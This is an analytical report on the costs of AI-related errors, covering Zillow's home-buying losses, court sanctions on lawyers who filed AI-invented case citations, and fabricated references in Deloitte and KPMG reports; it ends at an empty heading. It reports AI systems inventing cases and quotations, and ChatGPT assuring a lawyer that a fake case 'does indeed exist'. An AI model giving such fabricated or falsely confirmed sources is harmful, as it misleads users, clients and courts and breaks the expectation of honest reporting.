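A former pricing analyst gave the lawyers the most specific account. He said he could change other figures in his pricing spreadsheet, but not the amount the system added at the end. The system added money to about 10% of offers at first and to 90% by September 2021. The largest addition he remembered was $100,000. When he reviewed homes that had failed to sell, he always concluded that they would have sold at his own price. He had a reason to conclude this, since the company judged him partly on the accuracy of his valuations.

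Zillow's appeal is good evidence that these additions existed. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), the company argued that it had not revealed its "manual overlays" until after the period covered by the lawsuit, which would make little sense if there had been none.

The claim that analysts could not remove the additions is less certain. It comes from unnamed people, and some of those who spoke to reporters may also have spoken to the lawyers, so the accounts may not be independent. The accounts also differ on the amounts. The Wall Street Journal described additions of up to 7%, while another former employee put the average increase at 7% to 8% by July. The analyst recalled an addition of $75,000 on an $800,000 home, which is more than 9%.

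It is also unclear who or what set the amounts. Jaeger's lawyers allege that managers overrode the algorithm to buy more homes. But the former analyst believed the additions reflected the machine-learning team's forecast of prices 60 to 90 days ahead, although he could not say why he thought so. He said that when analysts complained, that team insisted the system was working properly. If he is right, the additions were also a model's advice, which Zillow followed over its analysts' objections.

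### A changing market, a shortage of workers or growth targets

Zillow blamed its forecasts. Barton said that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated", as Michigan Public (2021) reported. Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing-data company Zonda, said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that "COVID broke our models". A model adjusted to rapid growth will overestimate future prices when growth slows, even if prices never fall. That could explain why so many of Zillow's errors were overestimates.

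The investment bank KeyBanc found that Zillow had listed 66% of its homes for less than it paid, at an average discount of 4.5%. In Phoenix, the share was 93%. A sharper slowdown in Phoenix could have caused that difference, but so could larger additions to Zillow's offers there, because Zillow reportedly varied the additions by region. A slowdown can't explain why Zillow bought five times as many homes in the third quarter as in the first.

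In October 2021, Zillow gave a different reason for its pause, a backlog of repairs that it blamed on a shortage of workers and supplies. Zillow did have a backlog, having bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold just over 3,000. Krechevsky (2021) reports in *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* that Zillow's home-sales revenue fell about $250 million short of the midpoint of its forecast, mainly because of limits on renovation and resale.

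Jaeger's lawyers argue that Zillow caused much of the shortage by cutting what it paid contractors by about 20%. A contractor in California told Business Insider that Zillow paid $1.35 a foot for painting when its rival Redfin paid $2.25. A former employee said the number of homes waiting for repairs in one south-eastern market rose from about 700 in June to 1,000 in September.

Delays alone would not have produced a loss on this scale. Jaeger's lawyers estimate that holding a home cost about $208 a day, which comes to roughly $60 million a month for the 9,700 homes Zillow owned at the end of September. That monthly cost is about a tenth of the $544 million to $569 million in write-downs and expected losses. Delays also exposed Zillow to price changes for longer, so they may have made the other problems worse.

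The growth targets explain more of the loss than selection does. The write-down and expected losses come to about $30,000 to $31,000 for each of the 18,274 homes Zillow bought in the last two quarters of 2021. Zillow was trying to sell 7,000 homes for about $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so it had overpaid by roughly 7.4% to 7.8%. That is close to the 7% to 8% average increase the former employee described. In the worked example, selection alone would produce an overpayment of that size only if the model's errors were about 15% in each direction.

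This match suggests that the additions caused the loss, but doesn't prove it. Zillow had not yet sold most of these homes when it made its estimates, and a lower price forecast would produce the same figures. The most plausible explanation is that both causes contributed, with Zillow raising its offers to match a fast-rising market and buying most of its homes just before prices began to fall short of its forecasts.

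Opendoor, which stayed in the business, faced the same pandemic and the same competition for workers. It had started buying and reselling homes in 2014, four years before Zillow, so it had more experience. Contractors told Business Insider that Opendoor and Redfin often paid more than Zillow for the same work, which supports the view that Zillow's repair backlog was partly its own doing. Opendoor's survival doesn't show that it priced homes more accurately, because a company with more capital, higher fees or more patient investors can survive similar errors. Opendoor also had no large advertising business, so leaving the market would have hurt it far more than it hurt Zillow.

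### The cost to staff and shareholders

Zillow announced on 2 November 2021 that it would close Zillow Offers. The business had lost $421 million before tax on revenue of $1.17 billion in the third quarter, according to Builder. The company planned to cut about a quarter of its staff of more than 6,400. Its share price fell 32% in two days.

Jaeger sued on behalf of people who had bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November. In August, Zillow had credited its record number of home purchases to stronger pricing models and customer demand, without mentioning the additions to its offers. The lawsuit therefore concerned what Zillow told investors about its pricing, not a company's liability to customers who rely on its AI. Zillow's lawyers denied fraud and argued that the company had disclosed the risks of a new venture that "simply did not work out", quoted in KSL's *US Supreme Court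 won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*.

In 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington allowed the shareholders to sue as a group (*Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion*). The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in September 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in October 2026. A trial was scheduled for September 2027 (Beck, 2026, *Judge Sets 2027 Trial For Zillow Home-Flipping Investor Suit*).

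On 28 October 2026, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash to settle the case. It admitted no wrongdoing, and a judge still has to approve the deal. Stempel (2026) reports in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* that insurance will cover about $48 million, leaving Zillow to pay about $164.5 million. That is more than half of its original write-down. If the judge approves the settlement, no trial will decide whether the overpayments came mainly from the model or from the managers.

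Adding the fall in the share price to these losses would count some money twice, because the price fell partly in response to the losses on homes. The overpayments went to sellers, and one former employee told Bloomberg that owners were delighted to receive $50,000 more than their homes were worth. The overpayments therefore did less harm to society as a whole than to Zillow, although nobody benefited from the lost jobs or the months that homes stood empty.

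### Too much trust or too little room for error

If the shareholders' account is right, Zillow's managers paid more for homes than their algorithm and analysts recommended. That looks more like relying too little on advice that may have been right than simply accepting a model's wrong advice. But if the amounts they added came from a forecast by the machine-learning team, the managers relied too much on that forecast and ignored the analysts. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which description fits better.

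Zillow most clearly over-relied on its model earlier, when it built a business that needed forecasts accurate to within about 2%. A model with much larger errors can still be useful to homeowners, so the Zillow model's performance as a free guide to home values gave the company little reason to think it could support billions of dollars of purchases.

Zillow could afford its 2021 losses, since even $569 million was only about 18% of the $3.2 billion it had in cash and investments at the end of September. But similar errors would have been too expensive at the size it wanted to reach. Buying 5,000 homes a month at $400,000 each means spending $24 billion a year. At that volume, Zillow would lose $1.8 billion a year by overpaying 7.5%, and $480 million by overpaying even 2%. In ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company says operating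 at the necessary scale would have needed "too much equity capital" and made its earnings too volatile.

The losses are therefore better evidence that a business of the size Zillow planned could not withstand normal forecasting errors than that its employees trusted the model too much. Several employees did doubt the prices, but Zillow kept buying. The same model might have supported a smaller business that made lower offers and accepted that more sellers would refuse them.

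## Invented citations in court filings

A lawyer asks an AI system for earlier court decisions that support an argument, receives one that doesn't exist, and cites it to a judge. This mistake is much the same every time, whereas Zillow overpaid by a different amount on each home, which makes it hard to separate the size of its mistakes from how much money it had at risk. Judges have found invented citations in a claim over an injured knee, a trademark dispute and petitions by people facing deportation. Comparing these cases shows how the harm from the same mistake varies with what each one decides.

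### Why AI invents cases, and what a check costs

U.S. courts follow earlier decisions, so lawyers cite cases to support the points in a brief (a written argument). In 2023, ChatGPT gave a lawyer a citation to a case that does not exist, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)." The citation refers to page 1339 in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series, and to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

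A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, and legal citations follow a fairly standard format. The model can therefore fill in believable names, numbers and dates without looking anything up. The risk of invented citations is probably greatest when a user asks for cases that support a weak argument, because there may be no real ones.

The fixed format also makes an invented case easy to expose. Anyone can type the citation into a free website and see whether the case appears. The citation given for *Varghese* belongs to a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*. At two minutes each, checking 60 citations takes two hours. Free sites lack some unpublished decisions, so a real case will occasionally look fake, but the answer is usually clear. A lawyer can keep the real cases and discard the rest without deciding how far to trust the AI in general. Invented references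 turn up in consultants' reports too, but in court an opponent has a strong reason to look them up.

A cited case may be real and still not support the lawyer's argument. The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) distinguishes fabrications, such as *Varghese*, from inaccuracies, in which the AI misdescribes a real case. The judges think inaccuracies may do more damage in the long run, because a lawyer often has to read the case closely to notice them. They cite 2024 tests in which two research tools sold to lawyers gave fabricated or inaccurate answers to 17% and 33% of questions. Such tools retrieve real documents before answering, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that retrieval doesn't prevent these errors.

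Reading 60 cases at 15 minutes each takes 15 hours, far longer than confirming that they exist. But lawyers have to read what they cite whether or not they use AI, so most of that time isn't due to AI.

### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) describes what Mata's lawyers did next.

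Steven Schwartz, who did the legal work, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and thought was a kind of "super search engine". He first told it to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and it produced an argument without any cases. Without asking whether the argument was right, he then told it to "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and it invented cases.

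Schwartz confirmed on the research service that two of the cases were real. He looked for *Varghese* there and couldn't find it, though it's unclear from his testimony whether he searched before he first cited it. He assumed ChatGPT had found the case somewhere he couldn't reach.

His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz wasn't admitted to that court. LoDuca was the last person who could have caught the error, but he checked only the style and read none of the cases because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years.

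The lawyers filed the brief on 1 March 2023, and two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases. In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying he was on holiday, and then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. The *Varghese* excerpt, whose legal analysis Castel called "gibberish", begins with a woman's wrongful death claim and then turns into a man's complaint about an overbooked flight.

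At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case "does indeed exist". He later gave conflicting accounts of why he had asked. He did not admit using ChatGPT until 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face a penalty.

Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He ordered them and their firm to pay a total of $5,000, and to write to Mata and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake decisions. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had confessed in March or April.

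### A case lost by default

In another case in the same federal court in New York, similar errors ended a client's defence. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Failla describes a lawsuit that accused Affable Avenue of trademark infringement and unfair competition, among other things. The company's lawyer, Steven Feldman, asked her to dismiss the case in June 2025. His brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist.

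Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of the errors two days later. Feldman responded by asking MacMull to check his next draft. MacMull refused and told the court.

Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. His reply compared legal writing to the work of ancient scribes and attributed to the *Mata* decision a sentence from a law firm's web article about it. Failla reminded him that he had to verify what he cited. In August, two weeks before a hearing on his conduct, he submitted another brief that cited another nonexistent case. Failla then warned that she might enter a default judgment, which would make Affable lose without a ruling on its defence.

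At the hearing, Feldman said he had put the original brief through three rounds of review by AI programs. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis, the main legal databases, at a law library, but said he didn't have time. Failla disbelieved much of his account. Even if it were true, he would still have broken the rules, because he had not read the cases. AI systems often make the same errors, so the AI reviews were a poor substitute for looking up the citations.

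On 5 February 2026, Failla struck out Affable's motion and entered judgment against it. She weighed whether Feldman had acted in bad faith, how much he had harmed others, whether there was a pattern, whether he had corrected the errors, and whether he was likely to repeat them. She will set the damages after the claims against the other defendants are resolved. Affable might have lost anyway, so nobody can calculate how much the false citations cost it.

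### When the client could be deported

*LNU v. Blanche* concerned three people seeking asylum. Their lawyer, Mike Sethi, filed a brief that cited two invented cases and attributed false quotations to real ones. A law graduate without a licence had written the legal arguments. The firm said it banned AI and told its writers to check their citations, but no licensed lawyer read the cited cases. The government's lawyers didn't point out the fakes.

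Sethi's colleague William Rounds noticed the two missing cases while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then told the court that "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder" were typing errors for *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, which are real cases but don't support most of what the brief claimed. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible.

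The Ninth Circuit granted the asylum seekers' petition in November 2025, so the invented citations did not make them lose this stage of the case. In June 2026 the court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months.

In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, a Mexican man's petition to the Seventh Circuit, about half of the cases his lawyer cited were nonexistent or falsely labelled as Seventh Circuit decisions, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026). The brief also misstated testimony and the immigration judge's findings. The lawyer blamed a colleague who was not officially on the case and admitted that he hadn't reviewed the brief himself. Sawicki (2026) reports in *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse* that the court fined the lawyer $5,000 and rejected the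 petition on its merits. The fake citations may not have changed that result, but they left the client without an honest brief.

Urgency can make lawyers more likely to leave AI output unchecked when the stakes are highest. internetcases' *Immigration attorney hit with sanctions for using Claude* describes an emergency petition to stop a deportation. The lawyer was ill and short of time, so he had Claude Sonnet 4 draft a supplementary brief. He didn't check its quotations, although he knew that AI tools invent things. The court found that he had acted in bad faith, partly because the other side had warned him that quotations were fake.

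### Whether courts punish harm or conduct

Two disputes over money suggest that penalties for invented citations do not follow the stakes of the case. If they did, lawyers in deportation cases would fare worst and lawyers arguing over money would get off lightly. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a fee dispute between a lawyer and a Mississippi city, both sides cited invented authority, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) covers the other case, a patent dispute in Kansas.

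| What the case was about | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A lawyer's fee (*Withers*) | All four lawyers removed, two of them barred from the district for two years |
| An injured knee (*Mata*) | $5,000 shared by two lawyers and their firm |
| A trademark (*Flycatcher*) | Judgment against the client, with the lawyer open to a claim for legal fees |
| A patent (Kansas) | $5,000 and loss of admission to the court for one lawyer, $3,000 each for two others |
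| Deportation (*Perez-Castillo*) | $5,000 |
| Asylum (*LNU*) | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |

The penalties also do not match the harm to the client. The lawyers in *LNU* were suspended although their clients won, while the lawyer in *Perez-Castillo* paid a fine after his client lost.

The lawyers' conduct after someone found the error explains more about the penalties. The Ninth Circuit wrote that its penalty was severe because the lawyers had repeatedly lacked candour, and that an honest admission might have earned a lighter one. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes a similar statement from the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher v. Experian*, where a lawyer had to pay $2,500. Vaquill also describes a Colorado lawyer who found the problem before a hearing, said nothing and falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days.

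The Seventh Circuit treated a lawyer more leniently for her honesty in *Dec v. Mullin*. She had cited two nonexistent cases and a false quotation. *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that she denied using AI, explained that she had copied the material from another brief, and apologised for not checking it. The court only admonished her. *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief* (Bott, 2026) adds that she was a former chief immigration judge and that the court found her denial plausible. Two months later, the same court fined the lawyer in *Perez-Castillo* $5,000. He had shifted the blame, but his filings also contained many more errors, so honesty may explain only part of the difference.

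Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Castel and Failla both applied, directs judges towards the lawyer's conduct by limiting a penalty to what will deter the lawyer and others from repeating it. Castel states that a fine under the rule is not meant as compensation. A lawyer who hides an error or makes it again gives a judge more reason to think that a small fine won't be enough of a deterrent.

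Harm affects sanctions in narrower ways. Failla counted the time and money that the court and the other parties had spent because of Feldman, and an order to pay an opponent's legal fees is larger when the fake citations caused more work. But her five factors did not list harm to the lawyer's own client separately, and the default judgment added to that harm.

The cases are few and come from different courts, and judges have wide discretion. Konnath (2026), in *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*, reports that one Indiana judge recommended a $7,500 penalty for a brief and another cut it to $2,000. With that much variation, a weak link between penalties and stakes could easily go unnoticed.

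### Who bears the loss

Lawyers have too little reason to check citations when penalties don't rise with the stakes. Suppose that checking 60 citations takes two hours at $300 an hour, or $600, and that a lawyer who skips the check has a 5% chance of a judge discovering an invented case. Among the US cases involving a lawyer for which Vaquill found a recorded payment, the median payment was $3,000. A lawyer who feared only a payment of that size would skip the check, because the expected loss of $150 is less than the $600 the check costs.

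For the client, however, the value of the check rises with the amount at stake. If discovery of an invented citation brings a 10% chance of losing a case she would otherwise have won, the check is worth more than $600 to her when more than $120,000 depends on the outcome. The risks of suspension and lost business give the lawyer further reasons to check, but they don't necessarily grow with the client's loss.

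A malpractice claim can grow with the stakes of a case. US law generally binds clients to what their lawyers do, so the Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the client, Affable, would presumably have to sue its lawyer, Feldman. A successful malpractice suit could repay a company, but it can't give a deported person back the months or years spent away from home.

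Other clients can suffer too. The Ninth Circuit found invented cases in Sethi's briefs for two other clients, three in one brief and two in the other. His suspension also disrupts any case he had before that court.

Opponents pay to expose fake citations. Avianca's lawyers didn't ask for their costs, so the airline or its lawyers bore them, while Failla allowed MacMull to claim fees from Feldman. The largest sum Vaquill found in a US case involving a lawyer was $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Such totals can include fee awards as well as fines. An opponent loses most if the judge relies on a fake citation that nobody notices, in which case whoever filed it isn't penalized.

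Courts lose time they could have spent on other cases. Castel also lists the damage to judges whose names appear on fake decisions, and the risk that someone will defy a genuine ruling by claiming to doubt that it is real.

The person who signs a filing usually takes the blame, even if someone else used the AI. A Chicago judge ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 for signing a motion that cited a fake case in a lead-poisoning suit, and ordered his firm, Goldberg Segalla, to pay $49,500, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*. The colleague who reportedly used ChatGPT received no penalty. Somebody at the firm knew the risks of ChatGPT well, because Goldberg Segalla had published an article about them in 2023. Feldman's false quotation came from that article.

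### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of these cases. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations. He also includes some in which AI use was only alleged. On 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 entries, 1,492 of them from the United States. Vaquill counted the US entries:

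| US entries | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% of US entries |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% of US entries |
| Others, including experts, prosecutors and judges | About 20 | About 1% of US entries |
| Lawyers with a professional sanction | 116 | 20% of lawyer entries |
| Lawyers with a recorded payment | 158 | 27% of lawyer entries |
| Lawyers with a payment of $5,000 or more | 69 | 12% of lawyer entries |

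The outcomes overlap because a lawyer can be both fined and suspended. Many entries record only a warning or an order to explain. People who represent themselves don't risk losing a law licence, but they have no lawyer to sue for the mistake. In June 2023, eight days before the *Mata* penalty, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint against a mortgage company and ordered payment of the other side's fees.

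ChatGPT is the AI tool named most often in the record, but 30 to 40 of the lawyer entries mention a product sold to lawyers. A firm that banned only ChatGPT would not prevent those errors.

According to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the list grew from 149 entries in June 2025 to 690 by mid-December. That is about three new entries a day. Since then it has gained about five a day, at a similar pace before and after May 2026. Some of that growth may come from Charlotin finding older decisions. Wider use of AI can also produce more cases even if each answer is less likely to contain an invented citation.

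These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, and the list leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or that no court discussed. The 59% share also doesn't show that people without lawyers make the mistake at a higher rate. They may use AI more, or judges and opponents may check their filings more closely.

### Errors in judges' own orders

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that the problem has also involved judges and their clerks, and judges appear among the few US entries in Charlotin's list that involve neither a lawyer nor a self-represented party. An invented case in a judge's order can affect someone's money or freedom at once, whereas one in a brief has to get past an opponent and a judge before it can affect the result. When the error is in an order, the losing side has to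 find it and ask for a correction or appeal. Rule 11 doesn't deter judges from making these errors, because it covers lawyers and people who represent themselves, not judges.

Other lawyers may also cite the order, which gives the invented case a real source. Invented cases can spread even among people who know about them. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm filed a brief that listed three cases ChatGPT had invented among its authorities, though they soon noticed and corrected the error.

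## Deloitte's flawed government report and damage to reputation

Consultants who use AI can cite invented sources for the same reason lawyers do, but they have no judge to fine or suspend them. Their main risk is that clients stop trusting their work. In 2025, the Australian arm of Deloitte, one of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms, repaid part of its fee for a government report that contained invented references. The repayment was trivial for a firm of its size, and there is no good evidence so far that it lost business afterwards. KPMG, another of the four, withdrew a report in 2026 after several organisations disputed its claims about those organisations' use of AI.

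### A review of automated welfare penalties

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a set of rules and software that suspends welfare payments when people don't meet conditions such as looking for work. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to check whether the software followed the law and the department's own policy. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

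In its final report, dated 4 July 2025, Deloitte could not confirm that the system worked lawfully and found that it applied penalties "without sufficient safeguards". ACOSS, a welfare lobby group, quoted this finding in *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report* (2025) and used the review to argue that the government should scrap the framework. People's incomes could depend on whether officials believed the review.

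On 22 August, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent DEWR a list of errors that a welfare academic had noticed. The list appears in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* (2025), a set of letters and emails released under freedom-of-information law. Five days later, the journalist also asked about a court case, according to a separate DEWR release also titled *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025).

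| What Deloitte cited | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Lisa Burton Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* | The book does not exist, though Deloitte cited it on five pages |
| Lisa Burton Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion* | The book does not exist |
| Carolyn Adams, a 2012 law journal article | DEWR concluded that it does not exist |
| Terry Carney, a 2024 law journal article | The article in that issue has a different title |
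| A judge's words in *Amato v Commonwealth*, paragraphs 25 and 26 | The judge's orders contain neither the words nor those paragraphs |

The false quotation is more serious than the false book titles because Deloitte presented it as a judge's statement of the law in a review of whether a government system was lawful.

DEWR had looked at the footnotes before it accepted the report. On 1 July, an official sent Deloitte 12 formatting problems, nine of which concerned broken links. The citations to Burton Crawford's supposed books had no links, so this check could not expose them. After the newspaper asked questions, DEWR's staff looked up each reference. They could not find several other sources, but they also flagged ordinary slips, such as two accounting scholars whose first names Deloitte had swapped.

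### What Deloitte disclosed about AI

DEWR had agreed to one use of AI, a ChatGPT-based tool to help analyse the software's code. Deloitte described another use in a letter of 2 September, which the government released as the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025). Just before delivering the report, Deloitte's staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI system, to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to complete and format citations. A language model asked to "complete" a citation may fill any gap with something plausible. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

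Deloitte also told the Department of Finance that DEWR knew the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, disputed this on 8 September, writing that Deloitte had apologised immediately but had "at no point" told DEWR that AI was to blame. By her account, Deloitte had acknowledged that it did not follow its own policy on telling clients about AI. She asked the firm to repay the last instalment of its fee.

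DEWR posted a corrected version on Friday 3 October, just before a long weekend in much of the country. Region reports that the new version removed more than a dozen errors. Deloitte said in its letter about the changes that the methodology now mentioned the AI tool DEWR had approved for the code. It listed no similar disclosure for the citations, where AI had caused errors. DEWR replaced the report again in February 2026 with further corrections, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

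Deloitte maintains that the errors don't affect its findings. It may well be right, because the review also drew on the software's code, interviews and internal documents. But the interview records are not public, and outsiders could check only the publications the report cited, some of which didn't exist.

### The refund and the revenue

Deloitte repaid A$97,587. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of a newspaper article, reports that the firm's contracts with DEWR since 2021 total almost A$25 million. Deloitte (2026) gives the Australian firm's revenue for the year the errors came to light.

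| | Amount | Multiple of the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | A$97,587 | 1 |
| Fee for the review | About A$440,000 | 4.5 |
| Contracts with DEWR since 2021 | Almost A$25 million | About 250 |
| Revenue, year to May 2026 | A$2.55 billion | About 26,000 |

The refund was 22% of the fee and equal to about 20 minutes of the firm's revenue. A refund rarely exceeds the fee, but lost trust can affect every later contract. If distrust cost the firm 0.1% of one year's revenue, it would lose A$2.55 million, or 26 times the refund. Its profit would fall by less because it would avoid the cost of doing the work.

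The refund alone could justify a careful check. Looking up 150 references at 10 minutes each takes 25 hours, which costs A$7,500 at A$300 an hour. The check is worthwhile if it has at least a 7.7% chance of preventing the refund. If the firm also stands to lose A$2.55 million through distrust, a 0.3% chance of preventing both losses is enough.

### KPMG's false case studies

KPMG's report promoted the use of AI to potential clients, so there was no fee to repay. KPMG published it in October 2025 as *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, flagged several passages as AI inventions. The Financial Times then verified the errors, according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*. The false claims were about the use of AI by the bank UBS, the health service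 in Greater Manchester, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London, all of which disputed them.

City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reports GPTZero's finding that only five of the 45 citations in KPMG's report pointed accurately to a real source, and that about half of the cited claims appeared to be false or misattributed. The other claims may be true, since a citation with a garbled title can still lead to a genuine source. GPTZero benefits from publicity about AI errors, but the organisations' denials don't depend on its software.

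KPMG removed the report from its websites in June 2026 and began an internal review, People Matters reports. Careless use of AI search may have caused the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*. The article also quotes GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warning of "secondary hallucinations", in which people and AI systems repeat false claims from a trusted firm. KPMG's report had been available for about eight months, and withdrawing it doesn't correct anything others copied from it.

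A month later, KPMG was again advising companies on AI, and its *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) urges them to make clear who is accountable for the results of their AI projects.

### What makes reputational damage grow

Clients hire auditors and consultants partly because they cannot check the work themselves, so they judge it by the parts they can see. An invented footnote suggests that nobody checked the rest either. Such mistakes would do less harm to a furniture company, whose customers can inspect what they buy. Rishniw told Deloitte that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of its analysis. In a letter of apology, Deloitte's Australian chief executive accepted the point, acknowledged the firm's "position of trust" and admitted that staff did not follow its review processes (Deloitte, 2025).

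Such errors are far more visible when the client is a government. Australia's public register showed the value of the contract, senators questioned officials about it, and freedom-of-information requests made the letters public. A private client could have accepted a refund and kept quiet, so the known cases may overrepresent governments relative to companies.

Deloitte also lost the chance to report the problem itself. According to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a statement from the Australian Greens, a political party critical of the firm, finance officials learned of the errors from the media and called Deloitte's behaviour "troubling". If Deloitte had found the false references in July, it could have corrected them before an outsider noticed. Judges punished lawyers more for hiding errors than for making them, and clients may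 react the same way, though the Deloitte case alone can't establish that.

Repeated errors damage a firm's reputation more because they make bad luck a less likely explanation. Suppose a client thinks that 10% of firms are careless, and that invented references appear in 30% of careless firms' reports and 2% of careful firms' reports. After one report with invented references, the client should put the chance that the firm is careless at about 63%, and after a second, at about 96%.

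Deloitte soon faced similar accusations in Canada. Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors* says that a report for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which cost nearly C$1.6 million, cited articles that appeared not to exist. Deloitte's national firms are legally separate, so an error in Canada is weaker evidence about the Australian firm than the calculation assumes. The Australian senator Barbara Pocock linked the two cases anyway. Media Dragon (2025) describes a hearing in which she said that removing "one bad apple" from Deloitte would not change the firm's culture.

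Deloitte's division into separate legal entities protected it more from professional discipline than from criticism. In May 2026, the province's professional body for accountants said it could not investigate because the government had hired Deloitte Inc., not Deloitte LLP, according to a letter quoted in Canadian Accountant.

### Whether lasting damage has followed

Some clients continued to use Deloitte. Canada's federal government kept a C$1.1 million contract with the firm after the errors in Newfoundland became public. In February 2026, the country's Auditor General hired Deloitte for an audit worth C$29,058, according to the Government of Canada's *Contract Details*.

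The Australian evidence is less clear. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for a Senate hearing, lists several Deloitte contracts that were active in the second half of 2025, including two worth about A$7.5 million each. The list includes any contract active for even one day of that period, so it doesn't show that Deloitte won new work after August. The briefing also records no breaches of the government's code of conduct for suppliers, but that record covers only contracts worth at least A$2 million, so it leaves out the flawed review, which cost far less.

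In December 2025, the Department of Finance was reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). There is no public sign that the review led to a penalty. New procurement rules that took effect in November made clear that officials must consider a supplier's ethical conduct. The briefing does not connect the rules with Deloitte, and officials had received similar guidance in 2023 after a scandal at PwC, another Big Four firm.

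PwC's and KPMG's Australian firms have both faced limits on government work, though neither penalty resulted from an AI error. PwC suffered lasting damage after it misused confidential government information. It sold its government consulting business and agreed not to compete for most federal work until November 2028. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in procurement* (2025) describes it as "highly unlikely" that PwC will secure significant government work before then. KPMG lost the right to apply for government contracts in 2026 because of conduct in its audit business, as Michael West Media's *Scandal-hit KPMG rakes in billions, slashes jobs* (2026) reports.

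Deloitte's revenue shows little sign of harm. It fell from A$2.78 billion to A$2.55 billion in the year to May 2025, before anyone had reported the errors, and stayed level the following year, when they became public. It might have grown without the scandal, but total revenue is too crude a measure to tell, because losing all of DEWR's business would reduce it by only roughly A$5 million to A$6 million a year, or about 0.2%.

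Share prices can sometimes be used to estimate the damage to a company's reputation. Suppose a listed company worth A$1 billion loses 3% of its value (A$30 million), relative to similar companies, on the day an AI error becomes public. If refunds and legal costs account for A$1 million of the loss, the other A$29 million is an estimate of what investors expect the company to lose in future business. This method can't be used on Deloitte or KPMG, which have no publicly traded shares. It also works poorly when other bad news comes out at the same time, as happened at Zillow.

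The public evidence doesn't show lasting damage to Deloitte or KPMG from these reports. TechTarget's *4 AI incidents that harmed resilience efforts* states that KPMG suffered "a serious reputational loss", but cites no lost clients, fall in sales or opinion survey.

### What business leaders report about their own mistakes

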